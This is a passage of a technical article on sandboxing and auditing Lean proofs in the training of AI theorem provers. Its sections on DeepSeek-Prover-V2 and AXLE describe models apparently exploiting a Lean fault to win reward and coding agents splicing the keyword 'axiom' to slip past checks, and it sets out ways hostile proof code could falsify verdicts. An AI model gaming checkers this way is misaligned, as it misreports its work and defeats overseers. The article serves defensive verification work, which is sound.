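# Sandboxing and auditing proofs in the training and testing of AI theorem provers

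## What a proof checker confirms and what training rewards

An AI theorem prover is a language model that writes mathematical proofs in a formal language, which is precise enough for a program called a proof assistant to check every step. Most current work on AI provers uses Lean 4, which is both a proof assistant and a programming language. Developers train the models by reinforcement learning. The model writes proofs, Lean checks them, and the model receives a reward for each accepted proof, which makes similar output more likely.

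Training produces too many proofs for people to read before the model is rewarded. If the pipeline accepts an invalid proof (a false accept), the model learns from it just as it learns from a valid one. Developers can defend against this with sandboxing and auditing. Sandboxing confines the process that runs the model's code so that the code cannot reach the system that checks it. Auditing means rechecking accepted proofs with slower checks or human review. How much of either a pipeline needs depends on what Lean's acceptance establishes, which depends on which part of Lean accepted the proof.

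### From source text to the environment

Take a theorem about as short as they come:

```
theorem one_add_one : 1 + 1 = 2 := by rfl
```

The text between the colon and `:=` is the statement, and the proof comes after `:=`. Here the proof is a single tactic, a command that builds all or part of a proof. The tactic `rfl`, short for reflexivity, proves an equation by showing that both sides compute to the same result. Substantial proofs combine many tactics and rely heavily on Mathlib, the Lean community's library of formalized mathematics.

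The Lean Language Reference's *Elaboration and Compilation* describes what happens next. A parser turns the characters into a syntax tree. The elaborator, which makes up most of Lean, then expands abbreviations, determines that `1` and `2` are natural numbers and that `+` is their addition, and runs the tactic. It produces a term, which is an expression in Lean's small core language with every detail filled in. In that language, a statement is a type and a proof is a term of that type, so the kernel checks a proof by checking that the term has the right type. Here, it computes that 1 + 1 and 2 are the same number and accepts the term.

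Lean adds `one_add_one` to the environment, its collection of definitions, axioms and theorems, only after that. Later theorems can cite the theorem by name. When the file ends, Lean writes the file's additions to an olean file, a compiled file that other projects can import without redoing the work.

Lean's designers separated the kernel from the elaborator because users can extend the elaborator almost without limit, and their code may have bugs. A file can define new notation, tactics and commands, each of which takes effect from the next command onward. The kernel is small and rechecks whatever the elaborator sends it, so a buggy tactic normally causes nothing worse than a failed proof.

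Axioms are statements that enter the environment without proof. Lean has three standard ones: `propext` (equivalent propositions are equal), `Classical.choice` (the axiom of choice) and `Quot.sound` (a rule about quotients). Anyone can declare more, including false ones. The placeholder `sorry` stands for a missing proof, and Lean records its use with an axiom, `sorryAx`, from which any statement follows. The kernel accepts a proof that rests on `sorryAx` because, given that axiom, the term has the right type. The command `#print axioms` shows such dependencies. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends it because the check marks that Lean's editor shows beside a finished theorem appear even when an earlier lemma contains `sorry`.

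### How the verdict becomes a reward

*DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical training loop. In each iteration of reinforcement learning, the model wrote 32 candidate proofs for each of 256 theorems, and each of the 8,192 candidates received a reward of 1 if Lean verified it and 0 otherwise.

Developers used two methods to improve a model with the checker's verdicts. In expert iteration, the older and simpler one, the current model attempts the problems that remain unsolved, and the developers add every verified attempt to the data on which they fine-tune the next model. If the checker accepts an invalid proof, the next model learns from it as an example. The problem also leaves the unsolved list, so a valid proof may never replace the invalid one.

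Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) instead compares the candidates for one theorem with each other. He, Fried and Welleck (2025), in *Rewarding the Unlikely*, give the central quantity, the advantage of candidate *i*:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

The update makes candidates with a positive advantage more likely and the rest less likely. If all the candidates succeed or all fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns practically nothing from the group.

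With rewards of 0 and 1, the formula for the advantage of each success simplifies to √((G − k)/k), where *k* of the *G* candidates succeed. In a group of 32, the advantage is 1 if 16 succeed and √31, or about 5.6, if only one does, which is the largest value possible for a group of that size. If the model cannot yet prove a theorem and all 32 attempts fail, the group has no effect on training. But if one attempt passes because of a fault in the checking, it receives that largest advantage, and training pushes the model towards exploiting the fault.

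If a candidate has probability *p* of triggering such a fault, then at least one of *N* candidates will trigger it with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. A fault that one candidate in 10,000 triggers has about a 56% chance of appearing in a single iteration of 8,192 candidates, and it is almost certain to appear within ten iterations. GRPO clips its updates so that a candidate stops contributing once its probability has grown by a set factor (1.2 in He and colleagues' illustration), which slows the model's learning to exploit the fault but doesn't reverse it.

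In samples from their first 800 training problems, He and colleagues found that GRPO mostly reinforced accepted proofs that were already likely, and almost never the rarest ones in a group. A rare false accept may therefore go unreinforced when the group also contains ordinary successes. The risk is on hard theorems, where a false accept may be the only accepted proof. Their remedy, a bonus for unlikely successes, would strengthen rare false accepts along with the rare valid proofs it is meant for, because the formula uses only the verdict and the candidate's rank. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) scores single tactics as well as whole proofs, but its training signal still comes from Lean's verdict.

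The kernel of a proof checker is nearly "immune to spurious solutions", as He et al. describe formal verification, but pipelines in general are not. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, count at least three wrongly accepted proofs among those claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2.

It is less clear how much a false accept harms the model itself. Rute (2025), in *A better Lean checker*, started a long discussion of this on the Lean community's forum. One participant, the developer of a proof-checking tool, argued that a model that finds a hole in its checker will use it to maximize reward. Another, Chris Bailey, found it odd that DeepSeek's model had apparently not learned to use its exploit everywhere, and wondered whether training had suffered at all or whether only the published scores were wrong. Rute thought it was probably both. He also pointed out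 that a loophole that worked on every theorem would ruin the training run, and the developers would never release the resulting model. If he is right, false accepts in released models will tend to come from narrow faults that do too little damage for anyone to notice.

### Four claims and a condition

A reward of 1 is supposed to mean "the model proved this theorem". Spelled out, that is four claims:

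1. The theorem exists in the environment.
2. Its statement is the one that the developers set.
3. The kernel accepted its proof.
4. The proof depends only on permitted axioms.

Any one of them can fail while other checks succeed. For instance, rerunning the kernel on a compiled file checks only what the file contains, so an empty file passes. The second claim is easy to underrate. Rute gave a two-line example in which a local redefinition of addition lets Lean prove a statement that reads as false arithmetic. The file builds, rerunning the kernel finds no errors, the axiom list is clean, and the printed statement looks as it should. Only comparing the theorem with an independently written version exposes the difference.

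All four claims also assume that the candidate did not interfere with the checker. A Lean file can contain code that runs while Lean compiles it. The Lean Language Reference warns that such code can perform arbitrary actions and compromise the user's system, "after which no further meaningful checks are possible". The manual distinguishes honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, and it puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious group. A model's proofs can belong in that group without any intent to deceive, because the model may try millions of variations and repeat whatever earns reward.

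Each safeguard mainly addresses one of these. Statement matching compares the proved theorem with a trusted reference file that states the theorem with `sorry` in place of the proof. Replay rechecks the compiled declarations with the kernel in a fresh environment. An axiom whitelist lists the axioms a proof may depend on.

| Claim or condition | Safeguard | What can get past without it |
|---|---|---|
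| The theorem exists | Look-up by name, the first step of statement matching | A file that compiles without complaint and adds no theorem |
| The statement is the one set | Statement matching | A proof of an easier theorem under the same name |
| The kernel accepted the proof | Replay | A theorem that code in the file added to the environment unchecked |
| Only permitted axioms | Axiom whitelist | A proof that rests on `sorryAx` or an invented axiom |
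| No interference | Isolated execution, with time and memory limits | Code that alters the checker or starves it of resources |

Audits of accepted proofs have no row of their own because they can expose a failure in any of the five.

### Faults in the kernel, in Lean's commands and in the pipeline

When a false proof gets through, people tend to report that someone "broke Lean". That phrase covers three different events, with different remedies.

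Kernel faults are the most serious, because the kernel itself accepts a proof of a false statement. Lean had such faults in the summer of 2026. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) records one that Patrick Hulin found with the help of the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol. Exploiting it required hostile code in the same process as the kernel, where such code already had more direct ways to cheat, so running the kernel in a separate process was enough protection. A worse fault followed six days later. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), the kernel did not fully check certain nested data types, which let a malicious program obtain a proof of `False`, from which everything follows. The exploit worked even through comparator, the tool that the manual recommends for untrusted proofs, which builds the candidate in a sandbox, then replays the proof and matches the statement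 outside it. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) lists twelve kernel-related changes that followed and marks two of them, including the repair of that fault, as fixes for soundness bugs that affected comparator's users.

A new version of Lean can fix a kernel fault, and until it is available, users can also check proofs with a second kernel that someone else wrote. The *Comparator* page on Reservoir, Lean's package index, describes an option to run an independent kernel called nanoda beside the official one. Nanoda did not have the July fault, but it had a different bug, and the person who found the July fault showed that one proof could exploit both at once. Using two kernels makes it much harder to get an invalid proof accepted, but does not rule it out.

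The second kind of fault lies in Lean's user-facing layer, which comprises its messages, its editor display and the commands that report on a proof. The kernel has accepted nothing false, but Lean gives the user a wrong impression. Zhu (2025), in *apply? might suppress other warnings/errors*, reported the best-known case. In Lean 4.9.0, a tactic that searches the library for useful lemmas could, in certain proofs, suppress the error that should have followed. The file compiled with no errors or warnings, and the build succeeded. A replay also reported no problem, because the theorem had never entered the environment and there was nothing to replay. Kim Morrison, a Lean developer, called this a user interface bug and "not a soundness bug", since nobody could use the missing theorem to prove anything else. A checker that Rob Lewis had written for grading students caught it. On Lean 4.9.0 the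 checker reported that the submission did not contain the theorem, and on 4.15.0, where Lean did add the theorem, it reported a `sorry`. The same proof therefore fails the first claim on 4.9.0 and the fourth on 4.15.0. Morrison said the original form was fixed in version 4.13.0, but a variant that Zhu found afterwards lasted until 4.20.0.

The command that lists axioms has had faults of its own. In version 4.19.0, it could miss an axiom after an earlier error in the file. But in September 2026, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed a fault outside the kernel that the editor's check marks missed and the axiom list exposed.

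The people who run the training are responsible for pipeline faults. The typical fault is to accept a proof because Lean returned no error messages. This is an easy mistake in the many pipelines that use the Lean REPL, a program that keeps Lean running, accepts code as requests, and returns messages and proof states. Morrison thought any AI pipeline should itself verify that the theorem is in the environment. In the same thread, Rute remarked that DeepSeek's model had in practice exploited the REPL, and Zhu answered that the root cause was still Lean's own bug. Both were right, because repairing either the pipeline or Lean would have stopped those false accepts.

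Papers still sometimes misdescribe the suppressed error. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) calls it a "compiler vulnerability", although Lean's compiler, which turns definitions into executable code, was not involved. Ammanamanchi and colleagues correctly call it a frontend bug, but they also cite it as an example of something comparator does not address. That seems inconsistent with how comparator works, since a theorem missing from the environment cannot be matched against the reference file. A developer who mistakes a dropped error message for a kernel fault may upgrade Lean but leave the pipeline unchanged, so it still treats the absence of an error message as success.

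Even if all four claims are true and there are no faults, a reward of 1 shows only that the formal statement was proved, not that it expresses the problem its author had in mind. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* notes that it is easy to write a complicated definition, name it `TheRiemannHypothesis`, and prove something that has nothing to do with the Riemann hypothesis. For a theorem that Mathlib does not already state, the guide recommends having a Lean expert read the statement.

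## How a Lean REPL scores proofs and what it has let through

A training pipeline has to send Lean thousands of candidate proofs and read the result for each. Many pipelines do this through the Lean REPL (read-eval-print loop). Morrison (2023) announced it as a "primitive REPL" in *REPL for Lean 4*. Morrison called it "a pile of hacks" two years later, when AI developers were relying on it.

### Requests and replies

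The REPL reads requests and writes replies in JSON, a plain-text format for structured data. Its documentation, Reservoir's *A read-eval-print-loop for Lean 4*, describes two main ways to use it. In command mode, a request contains complete Lean commands, such as a theorem with its proof:

```
{"cmd": "theorem one_add_one : 1 + 1 = 2 := by rfl", "env": 0}
```

If Lean accepts the theorem and has nothing to remark on, the reply is very short:

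```
{"env": 1}
```

The number labels the environment after the command. A later request with `"env": 1` can use `one_add_one`, while a request with `"env": 0` starts from before the theorem existed, so a pipeline can backtrack by reusing an older number.

If Lean produces any messages, the reply also lists them, each with a severity (error, warning or info), a position and a text. If the command contains `sorry`, the reply lists each occurrence with the statement still to be proved there and a number for the proof state at that point.

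In tactic mode, the pipeline first sends the theorem with `sorry` as its proof, then sends tactics one at a time, each with the number of the proof state it should act on. Each reply gives a new state and its goals, the statements that remain to be proved. This mode suits provers that search step by step, because they can try many tactics from one state, while command mode suits models such as DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which write the whole proof at once.

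Pipelines keep the REPL running mainly to avoid reloading Mathlib for every candidate proof. Lean loads the library each time it checks a file that begins with `import Mathlib`, which in DeepSeek-Prover-V2's training would have meant 8,192 loads per iteration. With the REPL, each process imports Mathlib once, and the pipeline uses the resulting environment's number to start every candidate from there. The REPL can also save an environment to disk as an olean file, which records only what has changed since the imports, and another machine with the same imports can load it. The drawback is that candidates share a running process, so code in one may affect the next.

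### Success inferred from silence

No field in the documented reply confirms that Lean added the theorem, gives the statement it proved, or lists the axioms behind the proof. The environment number isn't a sign of success either, because the documentation's example of a failed command returns one too. Developers therefore score a proof by what is absent from the reply:

reward = 1 if no message is an error and no message warns of `sorry`; otherwise reward = 0

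This usually works because a failed proof normally produces an error and an unfinished one produces the warning "declaration uses 'sorry'". But Lean may also output neither because it dropped a message or because the submitted text contained no theorem.

DeepSeek's developers appear to have used this rule. Huajian Xin worked on DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 and on early parts of V2. In May 2025 he wrote in a Lean forum discussion of V2 that V1.5 had checked proofs with a very simple method that relied on warning messages, and that V2 should be using the same method.

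Several Lean experts in that discussion thought the method was wrong in principle. Eric Wieser didn't trust messages to show whether a proof is free of `sorry`. Leni Aniva, who works on Pantograph, another program through which software can operate Lean, explained that a client can overlook messages because they are only text in a log, whereas it has to deal with an exception. Aniva added that Lean has no single message for an incorrect proof, and that DeepSeek's engineers had not covered every way a proof can fail. Looking a theorem up by name avoids that problem because the pipeline only has to recognize success.

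### Tactic mode and the missing kernel check

Until April 2025, tactic mode had a worse gap because the REPL never sent tactic-mode proofs to the kernel (Morrison, 2025). In Morrison's thread, *request for help on the REPL*, Matěj Kripner posted examples in which the REPL accepted proofs of 1 = 0. In command mode, the kernel checked such proofs and Lean reported the errors.

Some of the accepted proofs were incomplete. While tactics run, the proof term has holes, which Lean calls metavariables, and the REPL's reply lists as goals the holes that the user still has to fill. Certain tactics emptied this list but left an unlisted hole in the proof. Two tactics were enough to make a problem from the 2002 AMC 12, an American school competition, appear solved in this way. Other proofs were circular. Tactic mode starts from a theorem whose proof is `sorry`, so the theorem could already be in the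 environment when the tactics ran, and a tactic could prove the theorem by citing the theorem itself. A pipeline that treated an empty list of goals as success would have rewarded both kinds of proof.

The REPL could call the kernel only once no goals remained, not after every tactic, because the kernel rejects any term that still has holes. LeanDojo, another toolkit for AI theorem proving, already checked proofs at that point, but it did not work with Lean 4.12 or later. Auguste Poiroux wrote a similar check for the REPL, and Morrison merged it on 10 April 2025. Replies in tactic mode gained a proof status, which read "Completed" only if the finished term had no holes, contained no `sorry` and passed the kernel.

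The same day, Poiroux found that the new check rejected a large class of valid proofs. On 11 April, Morrison merged a second change that fixed this and blocked the one circular proof that was still being accepted. Poiroux then believed that tactic mode no longer accepted any invalid proofs.

The REPL still rejected some valid proofs. Provers often state an intermediate claim, leave its proof as `sorry` and return to it later. The REPL gave the claim its own proof state, unconnected to the main proof. Even after the prover had finished both parts, the REPL counted neither as complete, because the main proof still contained the original `sorry` and the claim's proof state treated the main proof as an unfilled hole. Kripner thought a client could safely ignore the leftover `sorry` but not the hole, since ignoring holes would let some invalid proofs back in. The workaround was to prove the claim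 first and then send it again with its proof in place.

Poiroux preferred false rejects to false accepts in a tool that verifies proofs. RexWang, another participant, preferred false accepts during proof search, where a false reject can stop a prover from exploring a correct path. A false accept does less harm because the pipeline can check the completed proof again in command mode. RexWang's arrangement seems better for training, as long as the second check comes before the reward. But the second check was usually the message-based rule, and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 showed within weeks that this rule could also fail.

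### The DeepSeek-Prover-V2 proofs

DeepSeek published the model on 30 April 2025. It reported that the model solved 88.9% of the test half of miniF2F, a benchmark of 488 mostly competition problems, and 49 of the 657 problems in PutnamBench, which draws on the Putnam, a North American competition for undergraduates.

On 1 May, Wang Jingting pointed out in the forum discussion of Ren and colleagues' model that both PutnamBench proofs printed in the paper's appendix used the tactic `apply?` and proved nothing else of substance. A finished proof should not contain `apply?`, the library-search tactic whose fault Zhu reported. It prints suggestions for people still working on a proof, and if none closes the goal, it fills the gap with a `sorry` so that the user can carry on.

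One of the two proofs was for problem A4 of the 2005 Putnam. The problem gives an *n* × *n* matrix whose entries are all 1 or −1 and whose rows are mutually orthogonal, with an *a* × *b* block of ones. The task is to show that *ab* ≤ *n*. As Ammanamanchi and colleagues reproduce it, the model's proof unpacked the hypotheses, rewrote the inequality in terms of cardinal numbers (Mathlib's general measure of the size of sets), and called `apply?` to finish. It never used the orthogonality of the rows, without which the claim is false. Both printed proofs came from the smaller of DeepSeek's two models, which has 7 billion parameters, compared with 671 billion for the larger.

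Forum members then checked the miniF2F solutions that DeepSeek released, 217 from the test half and 222 from the validation half. Poiroux ran them through the REPL on Lean 4.9.0, the version DeepSeek used, and reported no problems. Minutes later, Pietro Monticone noticed an `apply?` in one of the validation solutions. The problem was to show that if *n* non-negative numbers have product 1, their sum is at least *n*. The proof left the essential step, the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means, to `apply?`. Poiroux missed this because his check relied on the same messages as DeepSeek's.

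Deming Xu searched all 439 files and found no other `apply?`. Xu also used Lean to look up each theorem by name and list its axioms, and this check failed for two theorems. For the `apply?` proof, Lean reported an unknown constant, meaning that the theorem did not exist. The other proof was valid but needed minutes of computation and, by RexWang's measurement, about 17.8 GB of memory. SafeVerify, a tool that compares a compiled submission with a compiled reference file, also rejected only the `apply?` proof once its developer, who posts as GasStationManager, had run the other proof on a larger machine. The one invalid solution out of 439 had added 0.4 percentage points to the validation score and nothing to the test score that DeepSeek advertised.

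#### How the warning disappeared

Finding the cause took longer. One theory was that the tactic's suggestions, some 800 lines of them in one run, had pushed the warning past a limit on the number of messages. Suspicion then fell on the REPL, until Thomas Zhu compiled the solutions in a new Lean 4.9.0 project without it and still got no warning about `sorry`. The fault was in Lean's own elaborator, and Zhu worked out the sequence:

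1. `apply?` filled the gap with a synthetic sorry, a special form that Lean reserves for places where it has already reported an error. To avoid repeating itself, Lean hides later errors that contain one. Any tactic that inserts a synthetic sorry should therefore log an error first, and `apply?` did not.
2. The proof also used a universe level that did not appear in the theorem's statement. (Lean sorts types into levels, called universes, to avoid paradoxes.) In the Putnam proof, the detour through cardinal numbers introduced it. Lean does not allow this, so it raised an error.
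3. The text of that error contained the synthetic sorry, so Lean hid it.
4. The hidden error still stopped Lean from processing the theorem any further. Lean never reached the step at which it sends the theorem to the kernel and warns about `sorry`.

Lean 4.9.0 gave no message only because the proof had both a stray universe level and a synthetic `sorry`. Without the stray level, Lean would have warned about the `sorry`, and if the `sorry` had been an ordinary one, it would have shown the universe error.

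These theorems never reached Lean's separate kernel, whose checking had not changed. The release announcement for Lean 4.9.0 had said that a major reorganization of Lean's internals did not make it less trustworthy, because the kernel "still checks every result just as before".

The checks that people tried on Lean 4.9.0 gave these results:

| Check | Result | What it reported |
|---|---|---|
| Messages from the REPL | Missed | No error and no warning about `sorry` |
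| Lean's editor display | Missed | No error and no warning about `sorry` |
| Building the project | Missed | Success |
| lean4checker, which replays a compiled file | Missed | Success, with no theorem to replay |
| `#print axioms` with the theorem's name | Caught | Unknown constant |
| Rob Lewis's autograder | Caught | Declaration not found in the submission |
| SafeVerify | Caught | Theorem not found in the submission |

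Only the checks that looked up the theorem by name caught the fault. The miniF2F proof produced warnings that some of its tactics never ran, but the scoring rule didn't take warnings into account. The Putnam proof of A4 produced no errors or warnings. The evidence is weaker for the other printed proof, of problem B4 from 2007, because its text has an indentation error and doesn't compile as printed, though Zhu thought it looked like the same fault.

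Kimina Lean Server also rejected the A4 proof, but for a different reason. It found the theorem and flagged it as depending on `sorry`, as one would expect from a newer version of Lean.

#### The PutnamBench score

The two invalid proofs cast doubt on all the PutnamBench results. InfoQ (2025) quoted Elliot Glazer, lead mathematician at the research organization Epoch AI, as saying the forum discussion suggested that the PutnamBench proofs "are nonsense". But George Tsoukalas, who maintains the leaderboard, ran all 49 submitted proofs through SafeVerify and reported on 3 June, in the discussion of Ren and colleagues' model, that they had all passed.

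The official score still fell to 47, the figure that later work such as *Goedel-Prover-V2* cites. Tsoukalas had found small mistakes in two of the 49 formal statements, which made them much easier than the original problems, and he sent DeepSeek corrected versions. The two lost points were for valid proofs of these faulty statements, and were unrelated to the two invalid proofs in the appendix. No check on the proofs alone could have found the mistakes in the statements.

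### Which versions of Lean had the fault

Tests on the forum found the fault in Lean 4.12.0 and earlier. In a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Ammanamanchi and colleagues place it in all versions before 4.20.0. These ranges match two separate repairs, of the original fault in 4.13.0 and of Zhu's variant in 4.20.0.

Zhu traced the first repair to a change that postponed the universe check and let Lean continue after the error. After that change, Lean added a theorem like DeepSeek's to the environment with its `sorry` and issued the usual warning. In the variant, `apply?` could still suppress both the error and the warning in another kind of definition. Ammanamanchi and colleagues cite the repair of that variant.

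Poiroux remarked that the whole discussion would never have happened if DeepSeek had used Lean 4.15.0, and for these particular proofs he was right.

Lean 4.9.0 dates from July 2024, so it was about ten months old when DeepSeek published the model. Poiroux thought that DeepSeek had probably built its tools and datasets around its own copies of Mathlib and the REPL, fixed at that version. Upgrading such a setup takes a lot of work. When RexWang reran the released miniF2F solutions on Lean 4.19.0, 73 of them failed, about one in six, mostly because Mathlib's theorems had changed names. Raising the recursion limit fixed only seven of the failures.

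Developers can update the REPL without updating Lean. Poiroux maintains a fork that brings the REPL's newer features, including the proof check for tactic mode, to Lean versions going back to a release candidate of 4.7.0. But when Poiroux tried the invalid miniF2F proof with a recent REPL on Lean 4.9.0, the warning was still missing because that version of Lean had never produced it. A pipeline on an old version needs a check that doesn't depend on Lean's messages. Such a check can be quick to set up. GasStationManager adapted SafeVerify to Lean 4.9.0 and ran it on DeepSeek's solutions within a day of being asked.

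### Whether the model exploited the fault

In the discussion of Ren and colleagues' model, Jason Rute first said the miniF2F proof was probably a case of an AI agent finding and exploiting a bug in Lean. The mathematician Patrick Massot asked him to stick to the facts. Massot thought DeepSeek was mainly at fault because its pipeline did not check that the kernel had accepted the proof. Rute conceded that he had been too sensationalist.

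Zhu at first saw no sign that the model had triggered the bug deliberately. Then he worked out the mechanism and realized that it involved the cardinal numbers, which the 7B model had introduced "completely out of the blue" in problems that didn't need them. They supplied the universe level without which `apply?` would have produced a warning. He concluded that the model probably had discovered and exploited the bug. A few days later, in a list of issues for DeepSeek to address, *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*, Rute (2025) wrote that its model had "learned" the combination.

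The first version of DeepSeek's paper noted that the 7B model used cardinal numbers and the larger model did not. Zhu thought that passage needed rewriting because the 7B model had probably discovered a way to exploit its proving environment. Xin recalled never seeing `apply?` in proofs from V1.5, which also points to V2's training as the source.

Bailey and Rute both raised the best argument against a learned exploit, which is that the model did not use the trick everywhere. The published scores for the larger model support this argument. It left 27 test problems and 22 validation problems unsolved, which is hard to explain if it had a trick that worked on any statement. Aniva answered that DeepSeek probably hadn't trained the model long enough for the trick to take over its output.

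Ren and colleagues revised their paper in the summer of 2025 and added an account of the episode. According to GasStationManager's summary on the forum, they acknowledged that the 7B model had used the bug to pass several PutnamBench problems, but wrote that the behaviour was "noticeably absent" from the 671B model's output. GasStationManager doubted the second claim because the invalid miniF2F proof had been among the published solutions, which seemed to come from the 671B model. DeepSeek had since removed the proof from the download, and the 671B model's score in one category of validation problems had dropped from 18 out of 18 to 17. The larger model therefore seems to have produced the fault at least once.

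For the 7B model, the evidence that training reinforced the fault is good but circumstantial. Cardinal numbers kept appearing in problems where they served no mathematical purpose, and they happened to hide the missing proof. For the 671B model, there is one known case in 439, which heavy sampling could have produced without any learning. The released files contain only one proof per solved problem, so they can't settle the question. Counting how often the pattern appeared at successive stages of training would provide much better evidence.

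### Gaps that remain in 2026

In May 2025 Poiroux suggested giving the REPL's command mode an explicit proof check, based on the one he wrote for tactic mode. As of late August 2026, the REPL's documentation on Reservoir still described no such check. The documented command-mode reply consists of an environment number, messages and any uses of `sorry`, so a developer who relies on it alone has to treat the absence of errors and `sorry` as a sign that the proof succeeded.

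After a candidate runs without errors, a pipeline can close part of this gap by sending a second request that starts from the resulting environment and lists the theorem's axioms by name. This normally exposes both a missing theorem and a `sorry`. Zhu recommended requiring both a clean build and a clean axiom list, because the axiom check exposes the missing theorem that the build accepts on Lean 4.9.0, and the build fails on a proof whose `sorry` did not show up in the axiom list on 4.19.0. He called this an ad hoc solution, since a future model might find another similar bug. The second request also runs in an environment that the candidate's code helped create, and it does not compare the theorem's statement with a reference file.

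The documentation still labels tactic mode experimental. Its sample replies show only a proof state and a list of goals, without the proof status that Poiroux added in April 2025, so a developer who follows them may again treat an empty list of goals as success. It also still describes a separate proof state for each `sorry`, which caused the false rejects. When a proof is completed in tactic mode, the REPL does not put the tactics back into the original theorem or return an environment that contains it. The client has to assemble the full proof and submit it in command mode to get a theorem that other tools can match or replay.

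Another documented flaw is that the REPL does not correctly restore scoped notations (abbreviations that apply only in part of a file) from an environment saved to disk. A valid proof that depends on one may therefore fail after a reload.

Aniva designed Pantograph to keep tighter control over what a model can submit. During proof search, it immediately rejects any tactic that produces a `sorry`, and it checks the proof again at the end. Model output is supposed to reach Lean only through this tactic interface. Pantograph can also process whole files, but Aniva, in the discussion of Ren and colleagues' model, called it "inherently unsafe" to let a model use that function because the model could add its own axioms. The REPL's command mode carries the same risk because it runs any Lean code the model writes.

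## Isolating the process that compiles a proof

The REPL is not unusual in running a model's code, because Lean can't compile any file without running parts of it. The tactics, notations and commands that a file defines are programs, called metaprograms because they operate on Lean code. The `#eval` command is the simplest illustration. It runs a program as soon as Lean reaches it, so this line prints its message during compilation:

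```
#eval IO.println "Lean is still compiling this file"
```

A metaprogram can just as easily write to a file, start another program or open a network connection.

AI systems have written metaprograms that get round checks. Xin, Schneidman and colleagues report in *AXLE* (2026) that, on the benchmark FormalQualBench, the coding agents Codex and OpenCode both submitted solutions that compiled but reached their goal by manipulating the elaborator. One solution assembled the word `axiom` from two pieces during compilation, so a search of the source for that keyword would have missed it, but an axiom whitelist catches it. No sandbox would have stopped that program, because it stayed inside Lean and a sandbox limits what a metaprogram can do to files, to other processes and over the network.

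In the forum thread *lockdown mode* (2025), a user proposed that Lean itself block such side effects by default. Henrik Böving, the developer of comparator, replied that Lean could not enforce this, because a tactic can include compiled C code that makes requests directly to the operating system, and only the operating system can block those requests. The user accepted the point.

### What needs protection

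| What to protect | What hostile code could do | Main defence |
|---|---|---|
| The verdict | Print "accept" itself, or alter the judge's memory | Decide in a separate process |
| The reference file | Replace the theorem with an easier one | Read-only access, or a fresh copy |
| Shared library files | Change a Mathlib definition that later proofs use | Read-only access |
| Other requests | Leave altered settings behind, or crash a shared process | A separate process for each request |
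| Credentials | Read access tokens from files or environment variables | Pass on only named variables, and keep secrets off the machine |
| The network | Send private data out, or fetch outside help | Block connections |

Other requests need protection from accidents too. A badly written candidate that crashes Lean can spoil the results of valid proofs sharing its process.

### Fresh processes, preloaded workers and warm pools

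The simplest arrangement is to start a new Lean process for each candidate proof and end it afterwards. One candidate's changes to Lean's memory then can't affect the next, and a crash loses only one result. But the process normally has all the permissions of the user who started it, so the candidate's code can still change files, read credentials and use the network. This arrangement is also slow because every process has to load Mathlib.

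AXLE, a cloud service from Axiom Math, avoids the loading time by keeping Mathlib loaded in memory, but still runs each request in its own sandboxed process. Any changes a request makes to definitions, options or memory disappear when its process ends. The sandbox also blocks network access and prevents the candidate from writing to the file system.

Isolation protects other candidates' results better than it protects the result of the candidate being checked. AXLE's strict check accepts a false theorem if code in the file adds it to the environment with the kernel check turned off. Replay would close this gap, but Xin and colleagues left it open for speed. They have not seen anyone exploit it in production.

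The Kimina Lean Server instead keeps a warm pool of many running REPL processes, and other programs send them proofs through a web interface. It also caches environments by header, the import lines at the top of a file, so a REPL that has already loaded Mathlib can take any candidate that begins with `import Mathlib`. When the cache is full, the server drops the least recently used header.

Reusing a process risks contamination between requests. Starting every candidate from the same environment number prevents it from using theorems that earlier candidates added, but doesn't undo changes that code made elsewhere in the process's memory or on disk. A valid proof might then fail, or an invalid one pass, because of what the same REPL had run before. The REPL also writes the reply that the pipeline scores, so hostile code in its process could falsify the result. Restarting each REPL regularly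 limits how long contamination can last, but candidates checked between restarts are still exposed. A pool also has no built-in sandbox, so the operator has to add one around it.

#### What isolation costs

Xin and colleagues compared the three arrangements on 5,000 proofs that an older DeepSeek model had written for competition-style problems. They ran each system on the same kind of cloud machine, with eight processors and 64 GiB of memory, and gave it eight requests at a time.

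| Arrangement | Median time | Time within which 90% finished | Requests per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh Lean process | 5.14 s | 9.81 s | 1.03 |
| AXLE, with isolation for each request | 1.05 s | 5.96 s | 2.09 |
| Kimina Lean Server, warm pool | 0.75 s | 6.38 s | 2.13 |

Isolation added 0.3 seconds to the median time but reduced throughput by only 2%, because slow proofs take up most of the machine's time. At these rates, one training iteration of 8,192 candidates would take about 65 minutes with AXLE, 64 with Kimina and 133 with fresh processes. AXLE's developers ran the comparison and switched off some of AXLE's logging so that both systems did the same work. Even if the real overhead were several times larger, isolating the candidates would be worth it.

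Adding workers helps only up to the number of processors. AXLE's throughput rose almost in proportion to the number of simultaneous requests, up to eight. At 16, throughput stayed at 2.09 requests a second, while the median time per request rose sharply to 4.68 seconds.

All three systems gave the same verdict on every proof: 4,708 passed, 287 failed and five ran out of time. This is good evidence that AXLE's isolation does not break ordinary proofs, but almost no evidence about how it handles hostile ones. The sample came from a published collection in which about 94% of the proofs were already known to compile, and nobody had chosen them to attack a checker. If no candidate interferes, a system with no protection gives the same verdicts as a perfectly isolated one. The three systems also did the same compilation work, so they would share any false accepts that come from relying on compilation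 alone.

Even for accidental contamination, 5,000 proofs is a small sample by the standards of training. With no disagreements in 5,000, the true disagreement rate could still be as high as 0.06% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval), or about five of the 8,192 candidates in each iteration.

### Containers and Landlock

A container gives a group of processes their own view of the file system and network settings. In *Can Lean REPL/LeanInteract be sandboxed?*, Voss (2025) sought similar isolation for a project that passed users' text to a language model and ran the Lean code it returned. One reply recommended Docker, the best-known container software.

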